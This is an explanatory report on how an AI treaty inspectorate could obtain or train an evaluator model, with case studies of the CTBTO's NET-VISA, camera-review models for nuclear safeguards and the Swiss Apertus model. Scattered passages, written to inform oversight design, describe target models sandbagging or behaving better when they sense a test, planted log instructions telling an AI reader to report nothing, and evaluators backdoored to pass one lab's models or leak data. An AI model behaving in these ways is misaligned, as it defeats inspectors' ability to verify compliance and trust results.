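# Training an evaluator model for an international AI inspectorate

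## What an inspectorate's evaluator model would do, and the ways to get one

An evaluator model is an AI model used to test another AI model or score its behaviour. Companies and government institutes rely on evaluator models because AI systems produce far more text and code than people can read. An international AI inspectorate, a body that checks whether the parties to an agreement on AI are keeping it, would need them for the same reason. If it borrowed one, the model would quite possibly come from a company or state that it had to inspect. It might instead train and own one. No AI inspectorate exists yet, and nobody has published a plan to train a model for one.

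### The bodies now proposed

Calls for an inspectorate, or something close to one, multiplied in 2026, but those described here do not amount to a design. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China, where the strongest models come from, did not sign, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common methods for evaluating and verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls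 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The closest thing to a design for an AI inspectorate is *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published in June 2026 on the website of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies disarmament. It proposes a purpose-built inspectorate with three layers. A monitoring network would continuously watch power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit sites when something looked odd or a state asked, and would routinely visit the largest facilities. Anomalies in computing use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state had to accuse another. The proposal draws on 99 verification mechanisms in past arms control treaties. Inspectors from an institution, rather than from the states themselves, appear in 47.4% of the multilateral mechanisms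 and 4.9% of the bilateral ones, so more than half of even the multilateral mechanisms had no inspectorate. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data and recommends that governments begin by overseeing their own labs and leave the international body for the long term.

Other plans would not create a new institution. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs and code.

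Much of the technical writing on verification is about chips, with little on the models that run on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, sets out to account for all large-scale computing and show that none of it went into forbidden work. The one evaluator model built for inspection in this literature is the "Evaluations Bot" that Scher and Thiergart imagined in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Rival countries would design this AI system together and run it on each other's models inside a data centre that both sides trusted. The bot would have access to everything but report only a result. Scher and Thiergart guessed that AI systems able to do such confidential work were one to four years away, and gave no training method or budget.

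### The jobs

"Evaluating a model" covers several kinds of work, and they differ a great deal in how capable the evaluator has to be.

Scoring answers against known solutions is the evaluator's least demanding task and doesn't require a strong model. Suppose an agreement limits how skilled a model may be at cyberattacks. Inspectors give the target model (the model under test) 300 practice computers, each with a secret string hidden behind its defences, and count how many strings it retrieves. Each string is the ground truth, a correct answer fixed independently of whatever does the scoring, and a few lines of ordinary code can compare it with the target's reply. Where answers vary in form, a small model can help by recognising that "0.75" and "three quarters" are the same answer.

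An evaluator model that reads the target's outputs and scores them is called a judge, and how capable it must be depends on what it has to distinguish. Suppose the inspectors ask the target, in forty different phrasings, for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A modest model can easily tell a refusal from an answer. A weak judge will struggle, however, to tell a working protocol from a plausible one with a mistake that would make it fail, because that requires knowledge of biology. (How well a judge can assess a model stronger than itself is a large, separate question.) Written scoring criteria help because an expert can put some of the missing knowledge into them, but only for mistakes the expert anticipated.

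An auditor is more active than a judge. It questions the target, sets up situations for it and follows up what it finds. In a typical exercise, the auditor might play the finance director of an invented company, give the target access to a mailbox and a ledger, and ask it over thirty messages to keep a loss out of a report to the regulator. The auditor writes the emails that the target opens and the results of every search it runs. These must all be consistent, because a target that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. This work needs a strong model. Scher and Thiergart list several reasons why an evaluation may miss what a target can do: the evaluators may lack access or resources, nobody may yet have discovered the technique that brings the ability out, or the developer or the model may underperform on purpose. A fixed list of questions is nearly useless against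 deliberate underperformance, so the auditor has to vary its approach and may have to retrain a copy of the target to see whether a hidden ability appears.

Tests also become less useful once their questions circulate, because the questions end up in training data and a high score may only show that the target has seen them before. An inspectorate would therefore want its evaluator to write new tests, for example 200 programs that each contain one planted security flaw. The evaluator must understand the subject about as well as the models it tests, or the tests will be too easy. A machine can confirm that a planted flaw is real by running a known attack on the program, however good or bad the evaluator is. No such check exists for tests of persuasion or honesty, so a weak evaluator's errors would carry over into the results.

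The evaluator's last job is to read companies' records. Choussat and Khoja point out that AI companies already store records of experiments and computing jobs, and that most also record their employees' screens and keystrokes. They propose that inspectors use AI agents to search this material for possible violations, then examine the suspicious parts themselves. If an agreement forbade AI systems to design their successors unsupervised, for example, the evaluator might go through six months of job records and pass fifty of them to a human inspector. There would be too few human inspectors to do the first pass. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, on which Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model their inspectorate, has about 100 inspectors for the whole world.

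A model that reads logs can miss most incriminating entries and still catch a serious violation. Scher and Thiergart make this point about filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, since a serious violation takes many queries and catching one is enough. If the model notices only 5% of incriminating entries and a violation leaves 100 of them, the chance of missing every one is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a lab determined to cheat would keep using any wording it found that the model overlooks. The lab could also plant a line in the logs instructing any AI that reads them to report nothing. False alarms are another problem, because one per thousand entries, over ten million entries, leaves 10,000 for staff to check. A mid-sized model could probably do this job if its makers had trained it hard to resist manipulation. Judges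 and auditors need the same resistance, because they also read text written by an interested party.

### Why own one

An inspectorate could rent a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and would probably get better auditing work from it than from a model of its own. The case for ownership starts with the risk that states will dismiss unwelcome findings as biased. If an American model concludes that a Chinese lab has broken a limit, Beijing will say that the model is biased towards its maker, and Washington would say the same if the roles were reversed. That suspicion would undermine the finding whether or not it was correct. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a neutral secretariat partly because states find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political, and the same argument applies to the inspectors' tools. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might direct "a company's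 own AI agents, or trusted external AIs". But a company's own agents are a questionable choice for finding its violations, and someone would still have to build the trusted external ones.

A backdoor is worse than this kind of bias, which a statistician could at least measure. A backdoor is behaviour that a developer trains into a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, such as a password, triggers it. A backdoored evaluator could behave perfectly in every trial, because the testers would not know the password, and then pass every model from one lab or leak what it read in another. Scher and Thiergart hope that joint design would give both countries confidence that their bot had no such flaw, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a rival who helps to build a verification tool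 gets a chance to hide something in it. Legal ownership of an evaluator therefore gives little assurance without provenance, the record of what the model was made from, by whom and on what machines.

An inspectorate could also lose access to its evaluator model. Companies retire models and change them without notice, so inspectors might be unable to repeat a test if a state disputes the finding a year later. Governments can also cut off access. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led forum that would provide impartial analysis of AI and make the technology available to participants who follow the rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. An inspectorate that got its evaluator on those terms could lose it in a dispute with the US government.

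An inspectorate can cheaply protect itself against losing access to a model without training one. It can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run the copy on its own machines for as long as it likes. The copy may still be biased or backdoored, and those two risks are the argument for training a model instead.

An inspectorate that owns its evaluator must also decide how much of it to show the states under inspection, a problem that renting mostly hides. *Who Watches the Watchers?*, a study of 128 arms control agreements, found that powers to monitor tend to grow with the burden of compliance, while the power to contest a finding lags behind. A state that cannot examine the evaluator has little to contest a finding with and more reason to distrust it. That favours a fully open model, whose developers publish the parameters, the code, and the training data or the means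 to rebuild it. But Scher and Thiergart would hide the workings of their proposed filters from the country under inspection, since a country that can study a filter can practise getting past it. Both considerations seem right to me.

### What training involves

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developers show the model a stretch of text and have it predict the next token. They then shift all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but continues text more readily than it follows instructions. Fine-tuning, a much shorter stage of training, turns it into an assistant or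 a judge.

Developers measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, only the active parameters count.

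Developers convert operations into GPU-hours, which have a price. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Scher and Thiergart give figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. During its training, a group of 128 Nvidia H100 chips processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens in about 6.2 seconds. By the rule, that is roughly 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ per hour. Newer chips are faster, but the proportions in the table still hold.

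| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 420,000 |
| Pretraining, medium | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million |
| Pretraining, size of Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million |
| Fine-tuning, medium | 100 billion | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 42 |

With 1,000 chips, the small pretraining run would take about 17 days and the largest nearly three years. These are ideal figures for one successful run and exclude the trial runs and breakdowns that every project has.

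Using a model takes far less compute than pretraining it. By the same authors' figures, Llama 3.1 405B reads about 5,000 tokens a second on 16 GPUs. At that speed, a billion tokens of company logs would take about 56 hours, or some 890 GPU-hours.

### Three routes to a model of one's own

Pretraining from scratch gives the inspectorate the most control. It chooses every document in the training data and knows which machines did the work, so it can show any state that asks a complete record of the model's origins. Public bodies can do this, and the Swiss model Apertus is an example. The resulting model will probably trail the frontier by a wide margin, because companies spend much more on computing and on the later stages of training. That gap hardly matters for scoring answers, but it may make the model unsuitable for auditing. The inspectorate would also need to use someone else's computers.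 Xinhua reported that participants at the November summit in Barbados where Guterres spoke proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, though the aim was to give poorer countries access.

Fine-tuning an open base model takes almost no computing, as the last row of the table shows. The main expense is the training examples, which might be thousands of transcripts that experts have scored by hand. The inspectorate gets most of the base model's ability and can specialise it for its own rules, but it also inherits the base model's faults. Fine-tuning on a hundred million tokens is a small addition to pretraining on ten trillion, and there is no good reason to expect it to remove a backdoor that nobody has found. This is a bigger concern if the base model is only open-weight, because outsiders then have to take the developer's word for how it was trained. If the model is fully open, they can inspect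 the data and in principle repeat the training.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An inspectorate might have a frontier model write a million scored evaluations, with reasons for each score, and train a smaller model to produce the same. Most of the computation goes into generating the teacher's outputs. At the 1,000 tokens a second that Scher and Thiergart give for Llama 3.1 405B on 16 chips, generating a billion tokens takes about 4,400 GPU-hours, while training a student of 10 billion parameters on them takes about 42. The student usually starts as an open base model, so distillation is often fine-tuning on examples from a model instead of human experts, and the inspectorate then has to vouch for both the teacher and the base model. If the teacher scores its own developer's models too leniently, the student will learn to do the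 same.

Distillation also depends on the teacher model's owner, who may forbid training on the model's outputs. Once the student model exists, nobody can withdraw it, but it will become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still work largely from protocols from 1997. An inspectorate that relied on distillation would have to ask a frontier company for permission again every year or two, and it might have inspected that company in the meantime.

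## NET-VISA and surveillance review: models that nuclear inspectorates trained for themselves

An AI inspectorate that trained its own evaluator would have precedents among treaty bodies. The test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna runs a model called NET-VISA, which learns from the organisation's records, and nuclear inspectors in Europe now train small models to review camera footage. These models are far simpler than language models, but their history shows how an international body gets a model built and tested, and how long it can take to persuade the states it monitors to rely on the model.

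### From vibrations to events

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and 187 states have signed it, but it takes effect only when all 44 states listed in the treaty have ratified it. In the meantime, a preparatory commission, usually known as the CTBTO, runs the treaty's monitoring network. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The rest detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, and infrasound (sound too low to hear) in the atmosphere. The readings go to the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna, which publishes lists of events and leaves the states to judge whether any was a nuclear test.

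A single station records only that something shook it. Software flags a "detection" whenever the signal over the last few moments is strong compared with the longer-term background, and the data centre must then work out which detections, across all stations, came from the same earthquake or explosion. This is hard, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), because nobody knows exactly how long waves take to travel between two points on Earth, up to 90% of the detections are false, and there are many thousands of them a day.

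Since 2001 the centre has relied on a program called Global Association. It divides the Earth's surface into a grid and searches for combinations of detections that would fit an event in each cell. Experts have to tune many of its settings by hand. It also takes little account of stations that detected nothing, although a lack of detections at a nearby station is good evidence that no event occurred. According to Arora and colleagues, it missed nearly one in three events in the size range that mattered, and about half of the events it reported were spurious.

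A team of human analysts therefore reviews the automatic list. They delete false events, add missed ones, and separate earthquakes that the program has merged into one event. They save every event they believe is real, and those that enough stations recorded go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which states receive. Through these corrections, the centre was building a large archive of raw detections paired with expert answers years before anybody planned to train a model on it.

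### How NET-VISA scores an event

NET-VISA consists of a statistical model of how events occur and how stations respond to them, together with a procedure for searching through possible explanations. If X is a possible set of events and Y is the set of detections, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X)

The left side is the probability that those events happened, given what the stations recorded. P(X) is the prior, the probability of such a set of events before anyone looks at the detections. P(Y | X) is the probability that the stations would have recorded what they did if those events had occurred. The software searches for the X that makes the product largest.

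Both terms contain much ordinary seismology. In the 2013 version of the prior, the worldwide rate was 4.6 events an hour, and events became ten times less frequent with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The other term gives the chance that each station detects each type of wave from an event of a given size, depth and distance. It also allows for errors in the measured arrival time and direction, and for each station's usual rate of false alarms.

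The search begins with the detections. NET-VISA proposes an event that could have caused some of them, then reassigns detections between events and tries random small changes to each event's place, time and size, keeping the best. At the end it deletes any event with a score below one. The event score is a ratio:

event score = probability that the event happened and produced these detections ÷ probability that there was no event and the detections were noise or the tail of an earlier signal

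Suppose, for example, that the odds of an event at a certain place and time start at 1 to 10,000, and that four stations each have a detection that is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. A fifth station is close enough to detect such an event nine times out of ten, but it recorded nothing, which multiplies the odds by 0.1. The score is 20⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10,000 = 1.6, so the software keeps the event. With only three matching detections, the score would be 0.08 and the software would discard the event.

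Many of the model's parameters come from the analysts' corrections. In the version that went into operation, a learning module ran once a week and re-estimated the seismic parameters from the most recent 60 days of events that the analysts had saved. For instance, if waves from distant earthquakes kept reaching one station half a second later than the standard tables predict, the module would build that delay into the model's predictions. The centre chose 60 days after trying several periods, using a measure that counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. The map of past earthquakes, which came from ten years of an outside catalogue, stayed fixed. So did the settings for sound in water and air, where there was less data.

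This training is much more modest than pretraining a language model. Scientists chose the form of the model from known physics and estimated its values from data. As a result, staff can see why NET-VISA accepted an event by looking up the database's scores for the event and for every detection assigned to it.

### From a workshop to the analysts' screens

The project began in March 2009, when the CTBTO held a workshop on what machine learning could do for the data centre. Researchers led by Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, took on the grouping of detections. The workshop also led to a platform that gives outside scientists access to CTBTO data. The platform had 60 users in 13 countries at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO.

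Nimar Arora and colleagues soon had a prototype, which they tested on seven days of data that it had not learned from. They found that it missed about 60% fewer events than Global Association without reporting more false ones. Arora's company, Bayesian Logic, continued the development, and he later reported that NET-VISA had been running continuously at the data centre since June 2012.

NET-VISA took another five years to reach daily operations. Developers extended the model to underwater sound and infrasound and built an interface for the analysts. Staff ran a full year of old data through the model. Le Bras, who worked on the project at the CTBTO, notes that experts from signatory states took part in the off-line testing. Their participation probably mattered for more than technical reasons, since those states would eventually have to agree to the change.

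In July 2017 the centre began producing a NET-VISA list alongside the old one, using the same kind of detections but at first only those from the main seismic stations. Two analysts tried it out. All the analysts used it from 1 January 2018, and that June the centre added the remaining types of station. Global Association remained the primary system throughout. The analysts reviewed its list first, then pressed what they called the NET-VISA button to see events that only the new model had found. This was a sensible way to introduce a model that people did not yet trust, because if NET-VISA failed, the analysts would lose some time on bad suggestions but would still have everything the old program had found.

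### How much better it was

The full-year test covered 2013, when Global Association produced 54,327 events and analysts saved 42,782. NET-VISA produced 62,487 events, which was further from the analysts' total, but its list agreed better with the Reviewed Event Bulletin on both of the centre's measures. It had a higher overlap (the share of bulletin events that an automatic list contains) and a lower inconsistency (the share of automatic events that are absent from the bulletin).

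The bulletin is an imperfect standard, because analysts make it by correcting Global Association's list and can miss events too. So staff also compared the lists with ground-truth events from the International Seismological Centre, which keeps a worldwide earthquake catalogue. The Centre's scientists had established these events independently of the CTBTO and located them to within 5 kilometres. Of these events, 93 were in all three lists (Global Association's, NET-VISA's and the analysts'), 20 were in NET-VISA's and the analysts' but not Global Association's, and 8 were only in the analysts'. NET-VISA found more of the events than either Global Association or the analysts.

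Two smaller trials tested whether analysts would accept the events that the model added. In the first, analysts reviewed 116 events that only NET-VISA had proposed, from three days that the centre had already finished. They judged 42 of them real, and 6 were large enough for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The existing process, including human review, had therefore missed about two bulletin-quality events a day. The second trial covered five days and first removed the events that analysts had found with another search tool, to see whether NET-VISA would find them unaided. Of the 177 events it proposed, 75 were real and 33 qualified for the bulletin. More than half of the proposed events in each trial were wrong, which is tolerable when an expert checks every one.

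In daily operation between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA's overlap with the Reviewed Event Bulletin averaged 86.4%, against 69.8% for Global Association. The share of bulletin events missed fell from about 30% to about 14%, a cut of 55%, which was close to the prototype's result. Inconsistency improved much less, from 55.9% to 52.5%. Some of the events that NET-VISA reported but the bulletin did not include were real but too small for the bulletin.

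The 86.4% probably overstates NET-VISA's performance a little, because by then the analysts were seeing its extra events, and any they accepted went into the bulletin against which the centre was scoring it. The 2013 figures do not have this problem, because the analysts made that year's bulletin without NET-VISA's help. The ground-truth comparison also avoids it.

The effect on the finished product was smaller because analysts had already been catching many of the events the old program missed. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,200 days after the change with two earlier periods of the same length. The analysts saved 4.6% more events, or about seven more a day. The number of events they added from search tools, after finishing the main automatic list, rose by 17.9%.

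NET-VISA surprised the staff by producing more than twice as many events as Global Association in the eastern Mediterranean (3,188 against 1,478), though it produced only about 1.16 times as many worldwide. The most likely reason was that it made far more use of secondary stations, including one on Crete, and analysts confirmed that at least some of the extra events were real. But nobody had fully explained the difference even after the model had been in use for two years. This was harmless with earthquakes, but an AI inspectorate would face much angrier demands for an explanation if its evaluator flagged one country's models twice as often as the previous one had.

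### A test where the ground is quiet

During the evaluation, somebody raised the concern that NET-VISA's prior might count against a real nuclear test. The prior gives a higher probability to events in places where they have happened before, and a state might test a bomb in a place with no earthquakes.

The designers had partly provided for this. In the 2013 version, 99.9% of the location prior followed past earthquakes, and the remaining 0.1% was spread evenly over the globe to allow for explosions anywhere. Every place therefore had at least a thousandth of the probability it would have had if events were equally likely everywhere. A few good detections can outweigh even a thousandfold reduction. In the invented example above, where each detection multiplied the odds by 20, three would be enough.

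The centre's staff also had a real case, North Korea's third nuclear test in 2013. The test's total score was 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, where the parts of a score add up, and its location contributed −12.7. The least favourable location of any event that year contributed −23.8, so moving the test there would have lowered its score by about 11 points.

I find this convincing for an explosion of that size, but less so for a faint one that only three or four stations detect, because its score might be so close to the cut-off that its location determines whether it passes. North Korea had also tested twice before 2013, so this was not quite a first explosion in a silent region. In practice, a first test may be fairly conspicuous. North Korea's, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, and the older program, Global Association, found it from 13 separate wave arrivals. Global Association also detected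 every later North Korean test, so NET-VISA had to match a perfect record on these tests before it could take over.

### Sixteen years to approval

Once NET-VISA was in daily use, the remaining step was for analysts to start from its results instead of Global Association's. Ali and colleagues recommended this change in 2023. That June, the centre was still testing a version that handled the entire sequence of automatic lists, according to *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023).

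*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts feared the weekly relearning might go wrong and disrupt operations. Their solution was to train on about ten years of data and then leave the parameters unchanged for a year or more. On eight weeks of events, overlap with the analysts' fuller list rose from 77.0% to 78.0%, and a combined error measure that penalises misses most heavily fell from 0.233 to 0.228. (These figures include smaller events, so they are not comparable with the 86.4%.) The gain in accuracy is slight, and the main benefit is stability. A suspicious state can also examine a model more easily if it stays the same for a year than if it changes every week.

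In 2025 the CTBTO's Working Group B, where signatory states deal with verification, accepted NET-VISA with these long-term parameters as the new starting point for analysts. Its waveform experts had reviewed six presentations on the plan. VCDNP's *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024) notes that all of the CTBTO's policy-making organs aim to decide by consensus, so a determined government could probably have delayed the change. The annual report gives no date for the switch, and NET-VISA was again on the agenda when the data centre invited national experts to CTBTO's *Online Technical Meeting on SHI Software at the IDC* in June 2026.

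That approval came sixteen years after the first workshop, though the model had outperformed the old program within about three. An AI inspectorate could not work at that pace if AI capabilities change as fast as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate. Some of the delay was specific to the CTBTO, which had a working system and good reason not to break it. But an AI inspectorate's members would also want to test a new evaluator before accepting its findings, and they would have to test each replacement too.

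The planned successor has been even slower to arrive and was still a research project in early 2020. The 2009 workshop envisaged it as a second stage that would analyse raw signals instead of ready-made detections. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reported that such a system found many more small events at the same precision and cut the average location error to a quarter.

States can check the data centre's work at each stage because they receive the raw data as well as the lists. For example, in *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Israel's national data centre found that fewer than half of the events in the first automatic list, which appears within an hour, made it into the analysts' list between 2014 and 2023. They also proposed a way to identify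 misformed events. The CTBTO also planned to release NET-VISA to authorised users in signatory states under an open-source licence. This openness is less risky for the CTBTO than it would be for an AI inspectorate, because knowing how NET-VISA scores an event does not help a state much in making an explosion quieter.

### Models that inspectors train camera by camera

Nuclear plant inspectors have a different problem: too much video. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks worldwide that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, and Euratom's inspectors do the same within the European Union. Both leave cameras in plants to record what happens between visits, and someone must then review the footage for signs that an operator moved material without declaring it.

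General image-recognition models are not much help off the shelf, because hardly any have learned to recognise the relevant equipment, and a movement that is routine in one hall may be suspicious in another. The Next Generation Model Trainer, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed with inspectors, therefore trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how each model builds on a large vision model, already trained on other images, that interprets the picture. Inspectors train only a very small classifier on top of it, which answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is relevant activity around a particular hatch.

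Inspectors train the classifier by labelling images, and two techniques reduce the number they have to label. With active learning, the software chooses which images to ask about, typically those whose labels would teach the classifier most. With label propagation, it applies an inspector's label to other images that closely resemble the first. The inspectors therefore don't need a machine-learning team on hand or permission to send sensitive footage elsewhere. The research group had been working towards this for some years, and its earlier paper, *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, was already aimed at inspectors as the users.

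According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cut the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11. Euratom is now introducing it in plants across the EU. The Centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but gives no miss rate. The miss rate matters more to an inspectorate than the time saved, because a filter that discarded every event would save even more time. The developers do test each model at length with inspectors after the quick initial training. They also ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates, and IAEA staff co-wrote the paper.

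Of the three routes to an evaluator, NET-VISA resembles training from scratch. The Model Trainer resembles fine-tuning, which carries the usual risk of inheriting a flaw from the underlying model. That risk is tolerable here partly because the tool only selects stretches of video for a person to watch.

*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of the IAEA's January 2025 workshop with outside experts, states that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance. It favours small models built for well-defined tasks, and it warns that fine-tuning a large language model takes considerable resources and needs regular updates. Even if the computing is cheap, staff would have to repeat the rest of the fine-tuning work whenever the model or the rules changed.

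### Tools from the states under inspection

The IAEA gets many of its tools from its member states. Its regular budget covers inspections, but developing new methods depends heavily on voluntary funding and in-kind help, as the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains. The European Commission and 23 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, run the Member State Support Programmes that provide most of this help.

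Divisions of the agency's safeguards department propose capabilities they need, and managers rank them by criteria such as urgency and cost. The department publishes the list and turns it into a two-year plan of specific projects for which partners can offer funds, equipment or people. In January 2026 the 17 highest priorities included AI tools for analysing verification data, and staff training in how to use them. The department has also set up an initiative called SGAi to find uses for AI and write rules for it.

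National laboratories do much of the technical work in this field. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a set of tools for searching surveillance images with models that handle both text and pictures. A reviewer can type a description of an object, and the software looks for it. The team tried the tools on images from a training exercise, processed the images overnight and showed participants the results on the last day. Governments also make smaller contributions. Several paid for outside experts to attend the IAEA's 2025 workshop, and Germany and Russia supplied staff.

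The IAEA accepts tools from the states it inspects. This works tolerably well because there are many donors, the agency sets the priorities, and its own staff test what arrives. An AI inspectorate could get much of its software the same way. The evaluator itself would be harder to get, because few countries can build a strong model and those countries have the most to hide. The IAEA is also exploring a fund that would take contributions from private companies, but the obvious corporate donors to an AI inspectorate would be the AI developers it inspects.

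### What earthquakes cannot do

The nuclear models have an easier task than an AI evaluator would, for reasons that have little to do with size. NET-VISA can learn from ten years of records because rock and monitoring stations change slowly, whereas an evaluator trained on AI models from ten years earlier would be of little use. The CTBTO could also check its model against earthquakes that other scientists had located to within 5 kilometres, but nobody keeps a comparable catalogue of AI models known to be honest or deceptive.

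The models differ most in what they observe. A state can try to muffle an explosion, but the seismic waves it produces travel the same way whether or not a station is recording. People in a nuclear plant know about the cameras and may behave better because of them. That suits the inspectors, because they want the material to stay in its cask, even if the camera is the reason it does. An AI model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave quite differently once the test is over.

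## Apertus: a national model trained in public, and what it cost

Swiss public universities have pretrained a language model and published nearly everything about how they did it. The model, Apertus (Latin for "open"), comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The developers released it in September 2025 and an upgrade, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026. An inspectorate that trained an evaluator from scratch would face much the same engineering work, and its evaluator would probably trail the best commercial models by a similar margin.

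### The builders and their machine

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 people in the core team and about 85 contributors, advisers and leads. Two of the advisers assessed the use of training data under Swiss law. The whole group is about as numerous as the inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, though many of its members presumably worked on the project only part-time.

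*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the machine from the perspective of CSCS, the centre that runs it. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU and an ordinary processor in one module. Every node, a single computer within the larger machine, has four of these chips. Apertus used up to 4,096 chips at a time. Alps also serves other sciences, including weather and climate modelling, and CSCS can move nodes between groups of users by changing labels in its management software. It lent Apertus extra nodes as the release deadline approached. At other times, higher-priority work took most of the machine, and Apertus got just enough nodes to keep making progress.

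Public institutions trained Apertus on a public computer. The price is hard to determine because their largest contribution was time on a machine the country already owned. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus takes up a significant share of the available public computing, and that Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, acknowledges that this allocation is debated. An inspectorate might get a similar grant of time from a host country, but it would then be competing with that country's scientists, and the host might itself be subject to inspection.

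The Swiss were also lucky with their timing. Alps was already running in early 2024, before the Biden administration announced a cap in January 2025 on exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect, but an inspectorate that had to order chips today would still depend on the goodwill of the US government.

### Checking the six million GPU-hours

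The compute rule gives the size of the larger model's training run:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Coles and colleagues measured about 723 tokens per second for each chip, with 4,096 chips working together. At that speed the run should take

15 trillion ÷ 723 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 5.8 million GPU-hours

and they report that it took over 6 million. Slow periods and repeated work could easily account for the difference.

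The compute rule provides a second check. Spread over 6 million GPU-hours, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP works out to about 290 trillion useful operations per second per chip. Meta got roughly 400 trillion from comparable chips when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, so the Swiss figure is plausible. At Meta's speed, the run would have needed about 4.4 million GPU-hours. A public body on a shared research computer should probably expect to use a third more GPU-hours than Meta would, or more, at least the first time.

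The timeline is also consistent. The team trained on 2,048 chips for the first 4.4 trillion tokens and then doubled the number of chips. At 723 tokens per second per chip, the two phases would take 34 and 41 days, or about 75 in all. The actual run lasted roughly three months, which leaves about two weeks for breakdowns and slow running. The whole project took longer, since preparation began in 2024, pretraining of both models ran from March to early August 2025, and the team then finished the later stages of training in time for release in early September.

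Version 1.5 was much cheaper, because the developers continued training the existing models instead of starting again. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, put the additional training at about 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. By the same rule:

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, small | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
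| Apertus 1.0, large | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.5, small (additional) | 8 billion | 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 1.5, large (additional) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |

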